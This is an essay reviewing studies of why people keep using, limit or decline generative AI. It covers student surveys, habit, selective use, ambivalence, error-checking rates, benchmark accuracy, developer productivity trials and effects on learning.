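Jia and colleagues also interviewed 15 of the teachers, choosing some who firmly intended to continue and some who did not. Teachers in both groups worried about errors and checked what AI gave them, but they differed in how much they minded. One teacher got ideas from AI and always checked the information herself. Another, less keen, said, "if I need to check everything again, it may not actually save time." Users can therefore strongly approve of AI without much faith in its accuracy, provided that checking seems worth the effort.

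Most of these models include only reasons to continue. *Understanding generative AI continuance intention* (Khan, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) added three barriers. The researchers gave paper questionnaires to 505 people in Bangladesh who had used generative AI, and estimated how eight perceptions were linked to their attitude towards it.

| Perception | Link to attitude |
|---|---|
| The AI is reliable | 0.27 |
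| It responds quickly and is easy to interact with | 0.16 |
| It helps with creative work | 0.15 |
| It adapts to me | 0.13 |
| It helps with analysis | 0.12 |
| I might regret relying on it (regret avoidance) | −0.19 |
| I prefer my familiar ways of working (inertia) | −0.09 |
| It threatens my privacy or security (perceived threat) | −0.05 |

Fear of regret mattered more than any other factor except reliability. Perceived threat hardly mattered, because it affected the intention to continue only through attitude. The coefficient between attitude and intention was 0.565, which leaves threat with an indirect effect of about −0.03. Users who worry about privacy are evidently almost as likely to continue as users who don't.

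The eight perceptions accounted for 69.5% of the differences in attitude, but attitude accounted for only 32% of the differences in intention (the square of its coefficient, 0.565, because it was the only predictor). Khan and colleagues therefore explain people's attitudes to generative AI much better than their intentions to keep using it. Many of their respondents also had little experience with it, since most had used it for less than a year and 63% used it only monthly or yearly.

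### Wanting to continue and wanting to stop

Users' reasons for wanting to continue differ partly from the reverse of their reasons for wanting to stop. *Understanding acceptance and resistance toward generative AI technologies* (Shrivastava, 2025) measured acceptance and resistance separately in 407 college students. Finding AI useful, easy and reliable was linked more strongly to higher acceptance (0.65) than to lower resistance (−0.32). Concerns about privacy, data security and ethics were linked more strongly to higher resistance (0.49) than to lower acceptance (−0.22). Making a chatbot more useful would therefore increase acceptance more than it reduced resistance, and a student could easily have high levels of both.

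The figure of 0.65 is probably too high, because Shrivastava counted "reliability" among the reasons for acceptance and "trust in AI" as part of acceptance itself. Saying that a tool is reliable is nearly the same as saying that you trust it. The acceptance scale also combined attitudes with current use, and did not measure whether students intended to keep using AI.

Anxiety shows the same asymmetry between continuing and stopping. It had almost no correlation with continued use among Hu's students (−0.06). But in *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (2026), anxiety was the stronger of two predictors of wanting to stop (0.46, compared with −0.32 for satisfaction). Teachers and students may differ, or anxious people may often wish they could stop but carry on anyway.

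People who want to continue don't all have the same reasons. A path coefficient averages over everyone in a sample, so it can hide two groups with opposite motives. In 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out, Wolf and Maier instead looked for combinations of motives that reliably went with a strong intention to continue. They found five such combinations among 279 users in the United States.

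One group of users who strongly intended to keep using ChatGPT found it useful and easy, but got no particular pleasure from learning, achieving things or being stimulated. Another group enjoyed learning and stimulation, and strongly intended to continue whether or not they found ChatGPT useful. The other three groups combined usefulness with one or more kinds of enjoyment. An accountant who wants her emails written and a hobbyist who likes seeing what ChatGPT produces could therefore give the same answers about whether they plan to continue. But the hobbyist might leave if ChatGPT became more accurate and duller, a change that would please the accountant.

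In 2023, almost everyone who strongly intended to keep using ChatGPT also found it new and easy to use. Novelty can hardly matter as much now that people have had chatbots for years, so at least some of those users must have found other reasons to continue or lost interest.

Wolf and Maier also looked for combinations that led to a weak intention, and found none. This could be because their list of motives didn't include principles such as consent or authorship. Too few people may also have wanted to stop for a pattern to form, since the average intention was 5.2 out of seven.

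### What students went back for

Stated intentions predict later behaviour only loosely, as Davis and colleagues found with office software. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, looked at behaviour directly. They paid 36 undergraduates at an American university $10 each for their complete ChatGPT histories, which came to 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. They sorted some messages into types by hand, had an AI model label the rest, and then examined which types were associated with using ChatGPT for longer.

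Students kept using ChatGPT longest if they used it for structured tasks with a clear result: writing code, emails and job applications, answering multiple-choice questions, and applying theories from their courses. These tasks tend to bring people back, because code has bugs and a covering letter needs changing for the next employer. Use fell during the spring break and the summer of 2023, so the students seem to have returned to ChatGPT mainly when they had work to do.

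This fits the surveys in which usefulness matters more than enjoyment. It is weaker evidence that people keep using AI because it helps them learn, since students who paste in quiz questions may only want the answers.

The exact sizes of these effects are implausible, however. For code writing, the estimated risk of stopping in any given week fell to a fiftieth. Ammari and colleagues used 23 types of message to explain the histories of only 34 students, and with so few students per type, chance can easily produce enormous effects. They also appear to have counted all 34 students as having stopped, although a log ends when its owner hands it over, and many of the students may have kept using ChatGPT afterwards.

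A second analysis, which predicted how much students would use ChatGPT the following week, gave a different result for errors from the first. Inconsistent answers were associated with less use a week later, but also with a much lower risk of ever stopping. Errors may have annoyed students for a few days without making them quit, or the heaviest users may have seen the most errors.

### Habit and dependence

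Most of the models above compare answers that the same person gave on the same questionnaire. A student who likes new gadgets, or who is in a good mood, may give high ratings throughout. Trust and continued use will then correlate even if trust does nothing to keep anyone using ChatGPT. People also like to seem consistent, and someone who has just reported relying on a tool every day will hesitate to call it useless.

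In Hu's study, students' intention to keep using ChatGPT correlated 0.98 with how much they said they already used it, so the two measures were practically the same. Students who said they intended to continue may have meant little more than that they used it a lot. Wolf and Maier reduced the problem of overlapping answers by asking about motives one week and intentions the next, but a lasting fondness for gadgets could still influence both answers.

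A strong intention to continue may also come from habit. *Determinants of Continuous Use Intention*, a master's thesis by Taheri (2025), surveyed 116 students in Germany, using statements such as "The use of ChatGPT has become a habit for me in my academic routine." Habit was the best predictor of the intention to continue (0.39), ahead of usefulness (0.24). Trust had no clear effect once the model included habit, although it was the strongest predictor in Hu's study and also mattered among the 323 American users in *ChatGPT across generations*.

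Satisfaction had no clear effect in Taheri's model either, but the satisfied students also had the strongest habits, and 116 people are too few to separate the two reliably. The result is therefore only weak evidence that students carry on whether or not they are satisfied. Students can also use ChatGPT out of habit and approve of it. In Taheri's preliminary interviews, students who used it for coding or daily planning said they turned to it automatically. Some of them may have stopped thinking about whether to use it because they had decided long ago that it was worth using.

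Other people continue because they would lose something by leaving. *Motivational determinants of continuance usage intention*, a survey of 446 people in the United States, found that users felt more committed to ChatGPT if they were satisfied with it and if they had invested more in it. Someone with two years of saved conversations might stay with a chatbot they no longer liked much. Pressure from others also has a small influence. Among the teachers in Jia and colleagues' study, official expectations, professional norms and the example of colleagues each had a link of between 0.12 and 0.21 to the intention to continue.

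Heavy users who say they can't stop are the hardest to tell apart from enthusiasts. Stephenson and Armstrong warn that some students already rely on AI so much that skills such as essay writing may be underdeveloped, but they don't estimate how many. They report that 15% of students use AI for friendship, company or advice, or to tackle loneliness. One said it gave them someone to talk to "when I don't have anyone". This student may be sincere in praising AI and also find it very hard to give up.

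The standard questions could identify some users who feel trapped, but averaging the answers can hide them. One of Bhattacherjee's three statements on continuing is about wishing to stop, and Wolf and Maier used a version of the same scale. A user might strongly agree with all three statements because she fully intends to keep using ChatGPT but wishes she didn't. She would score seven on each of the first two and one on the third, which is reverse-scored, so her average would be five. That is almost the same as the average in Wolf and Maier's sample, so she would look like a fairly contented user.

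That sample probably included few such people, because answers to the three statements closely matched one another overall. Researchers who already use this scale could count them by reporting answers to the third statement separately.

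## Why many users accept some uses and refuse others

Many people want to keep using generative AI, but not for everything. Klyshbekova and Forsberg (2026) took the title of their study, *Learning to use AI to help us but not to do it for us*, from a chemical engineering student who described this balanced stance in roughly those words. They surveyed 250 current and recent undergraduates in the UK and held two focus groups with four students each. Everyone in the focus groups already used AI, so they discussed which uses were acceptable rather than whether to use it at all.

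### The case for selective use

A piece of work has several parts, and only some of them are the reason for doing it. Lecturers set history essays so that students learn to build an argument from evidence. A student who doesn't know what "mercantilism" means has to find out, but looking it up doesn't teach her to argue. She can save a few minutes by asking a chatbot to explain the word and still get practice at arguing, but she loses that practice if she saves an afternoon by having the chatbot build the argument.

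The best argument for a balanced stance is that explaining and checking work are different from doing it, even though the same software can do all three. A student who refuses all help misses explanations that wouldn't have taken away her practice, as accepting all help would. Many of the benefits that enthusiastic students describe, such as a fresh explanation late at night, don't require AI to write anything they hand in. The damage to skill and authorship that other people fear comes mostly from having AI write that work.

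This argument is much weaker against the moral objections. Someone who believes that companies stole their training data, or who objects to the electricity AI uses, has the same objection to asking AI for a definition as to having it write a whole essay. Selective use may reduce the harm, but these users would still see some harm in every task.

The focus groups show how students apply the distinction. One materials engineering student looked up unfamiliar terms while the lecturer was still speaking. His lecturers didn't give out answers to the questions they set, so when he got stuck he asked AI for one to put him on the right track. He treated ChatGPT as a starting point because it was often inaccurate.

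In practice, the uses people accept can differ only slightly from those they refuse. A student of Japanese asked ChatGPT how to make an essay more academic, and it reworded everything. He said he would never just copy and paste the result, but he used it to see which parts of his analysis to develop, and the essay got a mark of 90. Whether he kept to his rule depended on what he did with the rewrite, which a marker couldn't see. A student of Korean found ChatGPT's explanations already so simple that he struggled to put them into his own words, and he was scared that the university's system would flag his work.

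How students use AI seems to affect what they get from it. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients. Those who had an AI tool and feedback from lecturers did best, while those who had the tool without feedback did worst and were the most confident. This supports putting conditions on AI use, but people who set their own conditions too loosely may be the last to notice.

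### Where students draw the line

The HEPI survey asked British undergraduates which uses of generative AI they typically considered acceptable for assessed work, and which they had tried.

| Use of AI for assessed work | Acceptable | Have done it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 58% | 61% |
| Summarising a relevant article | 50% | 49% |
| Suggesting ideas for research | 46% | 40% |
| Structuring the student's thoughts | 43% | 39% |
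| Searching the internet | 39% | 36% |
| Generating text that the student edits before including it | 23% | 25% |
| Generating text and editing it with a digital tool | 22% | 17% |
| Making visual aids, audio or other media | 18% | 13% |
| Including AI-generated text directly | 15% | 12% |
| None of these | 4% | 6% |

The largest drop in acceptance, 16 points, is between using AI to search the internet and using it to generate text that the student then edits. Students seem to mind AI writing the words more than helping with the thinking. Structuring an essay arguably takes more thought than drafting a paragraph of it, yet nearly twice as many students would let AI do the structuring. Editing the generated text raises acceptance only modestly, from 15% to 23%.

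The figures also show that many individual students accept some uses but not others. Since 58% accepted explanations and 15% accepted pasted text, at least 43% must have accepted explanations but not pasted text. An unticked box isn't quite a refusal, though. Although 42% of students left explanations unticked, only 4% said that none of the uses was acceptable. Some students probably ticked a few obvious boxes and moved on.

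The uses that students accept have also changed. In the 2024 survey, 66% of students accepted explanations, 3% accepted pasted text and 15% accepted none of the listed uses. Stephenson and Armstrong advise caution in comparing years because they add new options to the survey each year. On average, acceptance and use differed by 16 points in 2024 and by only four in 2026. Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that students formed views about AI before they used it, and that their use then rose to match those views. But acceptance of pasted text rose as well, so some students may have come to accept what they were already doing.

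Some respondents to Klyshbekova and Forsberg's survey also seem to distinguish between studying and assignments. About 74% used text-based AI tools for study at least once a month. When asked whether they used such tools for course assignments, only about 48% of those who answered yes or no said yes. Even if everyone who gave another answer did use AI for assignments, about a fifth of the sample must have used it for study at least monthly while saying that they did not use it for assignments.

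Students also differ in how they combine AI with traditional sources such as textbooks, lecture notes and ordinary web pages. In the HEPI survey, 34% leaned towards traditional sources, 37% leaned towards AI and 29% used both equally. Most of those who leaned one way still used both, and only 13% rarely used generative AI. Many students also use AI to find or understand traditional sources, 71% of them at least once a week.

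However, an even mix of sources is weak evidence of a balanced stance. One student may read the textbook for theory and ask a chatbot for worked examples because she has thought about what each is good for, while another may just use whichever is more convenient at the time.

### When experienced users decline

People who already use AI often choose not to use it in particular situations. In *Resistance to Generative AI*, Wells, Steffen and colleagues (2025) first asked experienced users to describe situations in which they had chosen not to use AI and to explain why. The researchers then turned the answers into a second survey, in which participants rated how likely they would be to use or avoid AI in each situation and how much various problems concerned them. The researchers compared these ratings to see which concerns were associated with avoiding AI.

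The situations studied ranged from schoolwork and poems to medical advice, major life decisions and eulogies. Concerns about the quality of the output, ethics and the loss of human connection all predicted that people would avoid using generative AI. So did aspects of personality, such as how much people need to feel connected to others. An article from BYU, the American university where most of the researchers work, also lists risk, including the use of private data, among the most common concerns.

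A person might turn down AI for both financial advice and a eulogy, but for different reasons. She may distrust the financial advice because it could be wrong, and a more accurate model might change her mind. A better-written eulogy wouldn't help if the mourners want to hear from someone who knew the dead man. Steffen suggests that people ask whether they are trying to learn something, finish quickly, present their own work or give somebody a gift. He compares AI to a hammer, which is useful for some jobs and counterproductive for others.

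Participants in the second survey rated imagined situations, and someone who says they would never use AI for a eulogy may feel differently when they have to write one. Still, the first stage shows that people can have reasons to decline AI for some tasks without rejecting it altogether. Many of their concerns match those of people who refuse all use, but these users weigh them separately for each task.

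Acceptance also depends on how difficult the task is. Mueller and Bruhin (2025), in *Developer Resistance to Generative AI Adoption*, found that software developers welcomed AI for moderately complex tasks but often rejected it for both simple and difficult ones. Junior and senior developers showed the same pattern, though for different reasons. One plausible explanation is that renaming a variable may take less time than asking for it, and an intricate piece of code may take longer to check than to write. A developer who thinks this way takes a balanced stance for practical reasons, not on principle, and she should accept AI for more tasks as the tools improve.

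### A rule, mixed feelings or no view

Marta with her rule about summaries, the ambivalent programmer and the indifferent clerk can all fall in the middle of a scale. A list of tasks would capture Marta's rule but not the programmer's mixed feelings, because the programmer might accept AI for debugging on Monday and refuse it on Thursday.

Psychologists often combine separate ratings of positive and negative feelings into a single ambivalence score. One common formula subtracts the difference between the two ratings from their average, so strong and evenly matched feelings score highest. On a scale from 0 to 4, the programmer's two 4s give a score of 4, and the clerk's two 0s give 0. An enthusiast with a positive rating of 4 and a negative rating of 0 has an average of 2 and a difference of 4, for a score of −2.

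The formula can mislead if the question is too broad. If Marta rates chatbots in general, she might give 3 for both feelings, thinking first of the good summaries and then of the invented claim. The resulting score of 3 would make her look nearly as torn as the programmer, although she has already made up her mind. Rating each task separately would avoid this. Researchers can also ask people directly whether they feel torn, since some hold opposing views comfortably.

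In *Exploring users' post-adoption use of generative AI*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 530 users on how ambivalence relates to what they do after adopting AI. In their model, ambivalence is linked to trust and fear, and through these emotions to both avoidance and extended use, which generally means using more of a tool's functions or applying it to more tasks. Ambivalence's links with trust and fear also varied with transparency, which is roughly how open a system is about how it works.

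Ambivalent users therefore don't necessarily settle for moderate use. The programmer might rely on AI for more of her work or avoid it, depending on whether her trust or her fear is stronger. But a survey can't establish that the emotions came first. Someone who has already stopped using AI for other reasons may report more fear because it fits what she has done.

In *Fad, Fraud, or Future?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied ambivalence about ChatGPT qualitatively. They traced people's acceptance, resistance and ambivalence to the technology itself, personal characteristics, organisations and social influences. They explained differences in use through people's emotional, ethical and practical experiences. They also described several paradoxes: simplicity and complexity, love and fear of technology, optimism and pessimism about it, independence and overdependence, and voluntary and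 compulsory use.

Some conflicts over generative AI can occur within one person. A new employee may feel more independent because she no longer has to ask colleagues for help, but less independent because she can't manage without ChatGPT. She may also have to use it for reports but choose to use it for emails. Love and fear of technology, however, could describe two different people in the same office. Ambivalence is a conflict within one person, so coworkers can be deeply divided without any of them being ambivalent.

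*The Role of Emotions and Beliefs in Shaping How Students and Instructors Navigate GenAI* reports that polarised attitudes were common among both students and instructors, but suggests that people who feel ambivalent or hopeful can reach a more nuanced understanding of AI. Ambivalence could then help users settle on a rule for which uses to accept. The programmer might, for instance, write the first version of any new function herself and use AI to look for bugs.

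Indifference is harder to study because people with no view have little to say in interviews. In a survey of 2,000 people in the UK for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 43% agreed that they would use AI in the future, 26% disagreed, and most of the rest took neither side. Bobby Duffy, director of the Policy Institute at King's, said in Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) that many people "don't yet have firm views". Counting them as balanced would overstate how common that stance is.

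### Sorting people by their viewpoints

In *Examining Student Teachers' Agency in an AI-Supported Learning Environment*, Chaaban, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied 22 student teachers in Qatar, all women, who had just spent a semester on a course with Cipherbot, a chatbot that answers from material the instructor has uploaded. The researchers used Q methodology, which makes people rank statements against one another, whereas an ordinary questionnaire lets them agree with every statement.

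Each student sorted 37 statements, such as "I disclose the use of AI in my assignments to ensure transparency," onto a grid running from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). The grid had two places at each end and more towards the middle, so a student who strongly agreed with ten statements still had to choose two for +5. Afterwards, the students explained why they had put statements at the extremes.

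The researchers then compared the grids of all 231 pairs of students. Two students who put the statements in nearly the same places have a correlation close to 1, and two whose grids are mirror images have a correlation of −1. Factor analysis ordinarily groups questions that people answer in similar ways, but in Q methodology it groups people who sort the statements in similar ways.

Each group of similar grids gives a factor, which represents a shared viewpoint. A student's loading is the correlation between her grid and that viewpoint. The researchers rotated the factors, which means adjusting them mathematically so that, as far as possible, each student loads strongly on one viewpoint and weakly on the others. They then averaged the grids of the students who belonged to each viewpoint into one model grid, giving more weight to students with higher loadings. They used the students' comments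 to interpret these model grids.

Three viewpoints together accounted for 45% of the variation in the grids. Eleven students were confident users who thought little about ethics or about how AI affected their learning ("I got this…just leave me alone"). Five found Cipherbot "helpful, but…", and three relied on it almost uncritically ("A blind date with Cipherbot"). Another three fitted none of these viewpoints. Chaaban and colleagues required a loading of at least 0.48 to assign a student to a viewpoint, although their own formula gives 0.42 for 37 statements, so an overly strict threshold may have left some students unclassified.

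The five students in the "helpful, but…" group gave +5 to the claims that AI helps with finding innovative solutions and gives constructive feedback, and −5 to the claims that it answers accurately and encourages critical thinking. They also ranked looking for additional sources and reflecting on how AI had affected their learning near the top. Their view is close to the focus-group student's "to help us but not to do it for us".

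Chaaban and colleagues call these five students "balanced users" and treat them as an ideal. But the students placed the statement about having a positive attitude to AI at −4, and the one about expecting it to keep playing a significant role in their academic work at −3. They may be closer to giving it up than the word "balanced" implies. This is hard to judge from the grid, because even a student who agrees with all 37 statements has to place some of them on the negative side.

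Q methodology can show that a viewpoint exists and which opinions go together in it, but not how common it is, so five out of 22 is not an estimate for student teachers in general. Researchers need larger samples for that, and cluster analysis has also found moderate groups in some of these.

In a second study, *What it means to learn with GenAI*, Chaaban, Jung and Jansen (2026) asked 31 student teachers to sort 44 statements based on theories of learning. They again found three viewpoints. Some students saw AI as a "sidekick" and others as a shortcut. A third group accepted that it was "here to stay" but was sceptical and thought that "old is gold". This third view could also count as balanced, but it sounds more like a general preference for older methods than a rule about which tasks to give to AI.

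### Whether people keep to their conditions

Many people with a balanced stance say that AI is fine as long as they check what it produces, but the King's College London survey suggests that many users often don't. It included 1,000 university students in Great Britain, 899 of whom used AI. Of these users, 85% had found problems with AI's work, but only 43% usually or always checked it before using it. Another 37% sometimes checked, and 19% rarely or never did. Among workers, 44% usually or always checked.

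The contrast is less damning than it looks. The 85% includes students who found the text bland or the tone wrong, which anyone can notice without looking up a source. Factual errors had affected 37% of the student users, and made-up sources, quotes or statistics had affected 31%. The question about checking also covered every kind of task. A student should certainly check a list of references, but she has nothing to verify in a list of possible essay titles. If she asks for both, she may accurately answer "sometimes" while checking everything that needs it.

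Even so, 19% is a lot of people to be using AI for study with hardly any checks, and 45% of students said the problems had caused moderate or serious trouble.

Another result from the same survey gives the balanced stance more support. Among students, 55% said they had deliberately done a task without AI to maintain their own skill, as did 41% of workers. Working without AI takes longer, so doing it is stronger evidence that someone follows a rule than saying they approve of one. But the survey relied on people's own accounts, and a student could truthfully say yes after doing it once.

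### The suspicion that moderation is the safe answer

People may also claim to be moderate because it sounds responsible. A student who says she uses AI for everything risks looking like a cheat, and one who refuses it may look out of date, but one who says she uses it only to explain things should satisfy nearly everyone. Universities also give mixed signals. In the King's survey, 33% of students said that their university encouraged them to use AI and 35% said that it discouraged them.

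Students feel this pressure. One student in Klyshbekova and Forsberg's focus groups said the stigma made her "really scared to use it sometimes", especially for help with essays. Another had to fill in a form listing every use of AI, even searches, and said this sometimes put him off. Such students have a reason to describe their use cautiously.

Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University surveyed more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). Of those who used AI in their studies, 67% said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if instructed not to. Only 5.2% of habitual users admitted to using it always or most of the time when they knew it was forbidden. Several readers raised the same doubt, commenting that students would hardly tell the truth about this.

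The readers have a point about the exact figures. The survey also found that 32% of students didn't use AI for their studies at all, far more than in the HEPI survey. Some may have been hiding their use. But HEPI asked about a long list of specific uses, so a student who occasionally reads an AI summary might tick one of them and still honestly consider herself a non-user.

However, fear of disapproval can't explain everything. Klyshbekova and Forsberg point out that their survey was anonymous, which should reduce the temptation to give respectable answers. In the HEPI survey, 12% of students admitted pasting AI text straight into assessed work and 15% called it acceptable, even though both answers risked disapproval.

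Chaaban and colleagues' first study is an even better test of whether students simply gave the answer that authority figures wanted. The students sorted their statements for a project led by their own instructor, who had talked about ethics and critical use all semester. If they were trying to please her or him, most should have looked balanced, but only five did. The two less cautious viewpoints, which covered 14 students, both put disclosing AI use at −4.

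Which view of AI is safe to express also depends on who is listening. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes research in which employees appeared to follow their employers' instructions to use AI, but privately criticised it, mocked it or found ways round it. Even some of the enthusiasts responsible for introducing it had private doubts. In such workplaces, enthusiasm is the safe view to express, and some people may be hiding a balanced one.

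People outside universities and workplaces have less reason to please anyone, yet many still report limits on their AI use. *The Imminent Burst*, an article in Roar News, a King's student newspaper, describes a separate survey of 2,055 UK adults in which almost half said they were limiting their use of AI. "Limiting" could mean using AI only for certain tasks or hardly using it at all, so the share who accept some uses and refuse others is probably smaller.

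## The facts in dispute: errors, time saved, learning and energy use

A student who lets a chatbot explain a theory but writes the essay herself assumes that the explanation will probably be right, that it will save her time, and that she would learn less if the chatbot wrote the essay too. People who reject AI and people who endorse it often disagree about these factual claims. Researchers have tested most of them, but on models of very different ages. A 2023 trial is a poor guide to how accurate chatbots are now, though it may still be a fair guide to how people learn with them.

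### How often AI is wrong

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, all released since July 2026, on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, asked each model every question six times, without giving it web search or other tools.

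The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered correctly 97.8% of the time, and the weakest, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 68.7%. To measure consistency as well, Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in families of four that need the same skill but differ in names or layout. They then estimated the share of families in which a model would answer all four questions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The estimate was 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Flash-Lite, and it averaged 85.8% for the five best models.

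Small differences in accuracy grow over many answers. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers but 29.4 points behind on whole families of 16. Someone who asks a few questions a day might not notice the difference, but a company that uses AI to read thousands of invoices would.

Asking the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same question again is a poor way to check its answer. It had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four attempts, almost the same as its chance on a single attempt, so when it was wrong it was nearly always wrong every time. Most of the failures that the researchers examined also came without warning. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 7% of their failures, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%.

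Error rates on everyday questions should be lower than these figures, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one older model had got wrong. People working alone with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models, but they made different mistakes. Logical deduction was hardest for people and almost always easy for the models. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects.

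For short written questions, the evidence on errors now supports people who endorse AI, at least if they use a strong model. But it supports caution for images and any work that nobody will check. The exam did not test whether models invent references, so Marta still has good reason to check anything she cites.

Two people can also have different experiences of the same product, because many models let the user choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning before it answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got whole families right 67.6% of the time at its highest setting and 35.3% at a low one.

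### Whether AI saves time

The first workplace trials gave encouraging results. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists several. In one, customer-support staff became 14% to 15% more productive (34% for novices), and in another, software developers produced 26% more. All of these trials tested early tools that answered questions or completed lines of code. Developers now also use AI agents, which can carry out a whole task from a short instruction.

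A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cast doubt on those gains. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who were given 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

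The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

METR has since updated this finding with a second trial, run between August 2025 and early 2026 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Chance alone could explain either result, because the plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

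The second trial also missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks this selection effect made the trial understate the time saved. METR also found it hard to measure the hours of developers who ran several agents at once.

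In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved developers 6% of their time overall, but 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps, even if they overestimate how much.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Work can become more valuable without getting faster, for example when a developer uses AI to add documentation she would otherwise have skipped. METR doubts that the gains are so large. Its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

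Newer agents don't save time on everything either. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers at a company tried agents on their own kind of work on two days. The agent matched or beat unaided work on both days for only one task, which involved writing highly repetitive code. The developers had little experience with agents, and the gap in code quality narrowed by the second day.

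Experienced programmers probably save time with current tools, as endorsers believe, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. The scientists who told O'Brien and colleagues that AI wasted their time may have been right about their own work, especially if they were changing code they knew well. There is less recent evidence for people who mainly write emails and reports. Early trials found large time savings in professional writing, mostly among less skilled writers, but they used models that are now several years old.

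### What people learn

Saving time on a task can mean learning less from it. In the best-known trial, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of about 1,000 high-school students GPT-4, a 2023 model, for maths practice. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the students with unrestricted access did 48% better than the others during practice, but 17% worse in an exam without AI.

Newer models can have a similar effect. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults a series of fraction problems. Some could ask GPT-5, a 2025 model that already had the solutions, until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the second experiment, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of these last problems and the others solved 77%. The gap was wider in the first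 experiment, 57% against 74%, but the researchers may have excluded more of the weaker participants from the group without AI. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and participants earned the same however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to learn.

Professionals can also learn less when they use AI for unfamiliar work. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library they didn't know, half of them with help from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who accept AI on condition that they check its work may therefore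 not be learning how to check it.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. In spring 2025 they gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use GPT-4o. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. They also broke the test's rules more often, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. On a second test a week later, nobody broke the rules and the AI group scored 3.9 points higher, a gap just short of statistical significance. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

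How people use AI seems to explain much of the disagreement between these trials. The table shows how well people performed without AI after using it in different ways.

| Trial and measure | Never had AI | Got answers or finished work from AI | Got hints or explanations from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: fraction problems solved | 77% | 65% | 76% |
| Shen and Tamkin: quiz score | 67% | 24–39% | 65–86% |
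| Contractor and Reyes: test a week later, in standard deviations | 0 (baseline) | −0.24 | +0.24 |

Shen and Tamkin give ranges because they grouped the programmers by six patterns of use, three of which involved thinking hard about the task. The 86% came from programmers who had AI write the code and then made sure they understood it. The −0.24 figure is very uncertain because it comes from the 9% of AI users who only had AI do the work for them.

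People chose how to use AI, so those who were weaker or less motivated may have been more likely to ask for answers. Liu and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in a test beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely in their trial. Experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using the same tool provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, and in four of them people learned more when the researchers steered them away from ready-made answers. They also describe a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students did equally well in exams, while those who rushed did worse.

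A chatbot acting as a tutor can teach about as well as a person, at least in a one-hour session. In summer 2026, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 students practice tests for the GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate courses. Between the tests, students spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors or a human tutor, or watched unrelated videos. Those with AI tutors improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, and about as much as those with human tutors. For the verbal questions alone, the results were too uncertain to establish that AI and human tutors were equally good.

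Handshake AI, the company behind the study, tested students immediately and did not check what they remembered later. It also did not compare using AI with studying a textbook alone for an hour, which is the alternative most students have.

Feedback may matter as much as the tool. In the medical-student study that Stephenson and Armstrong describe, even students who diagnosed virtual patients with no help did better than those who had only the AI tool. Professor Rakesh Patel, one of the researchers, compared the latter group's overconfidence to giving learners a powerful sports car before they can drive. Stephenson and Armstrong do not give scores or the number of students. The tool, Isabel Clinical Educator, is specialised, so the result may not apply to ordinary chatbots.

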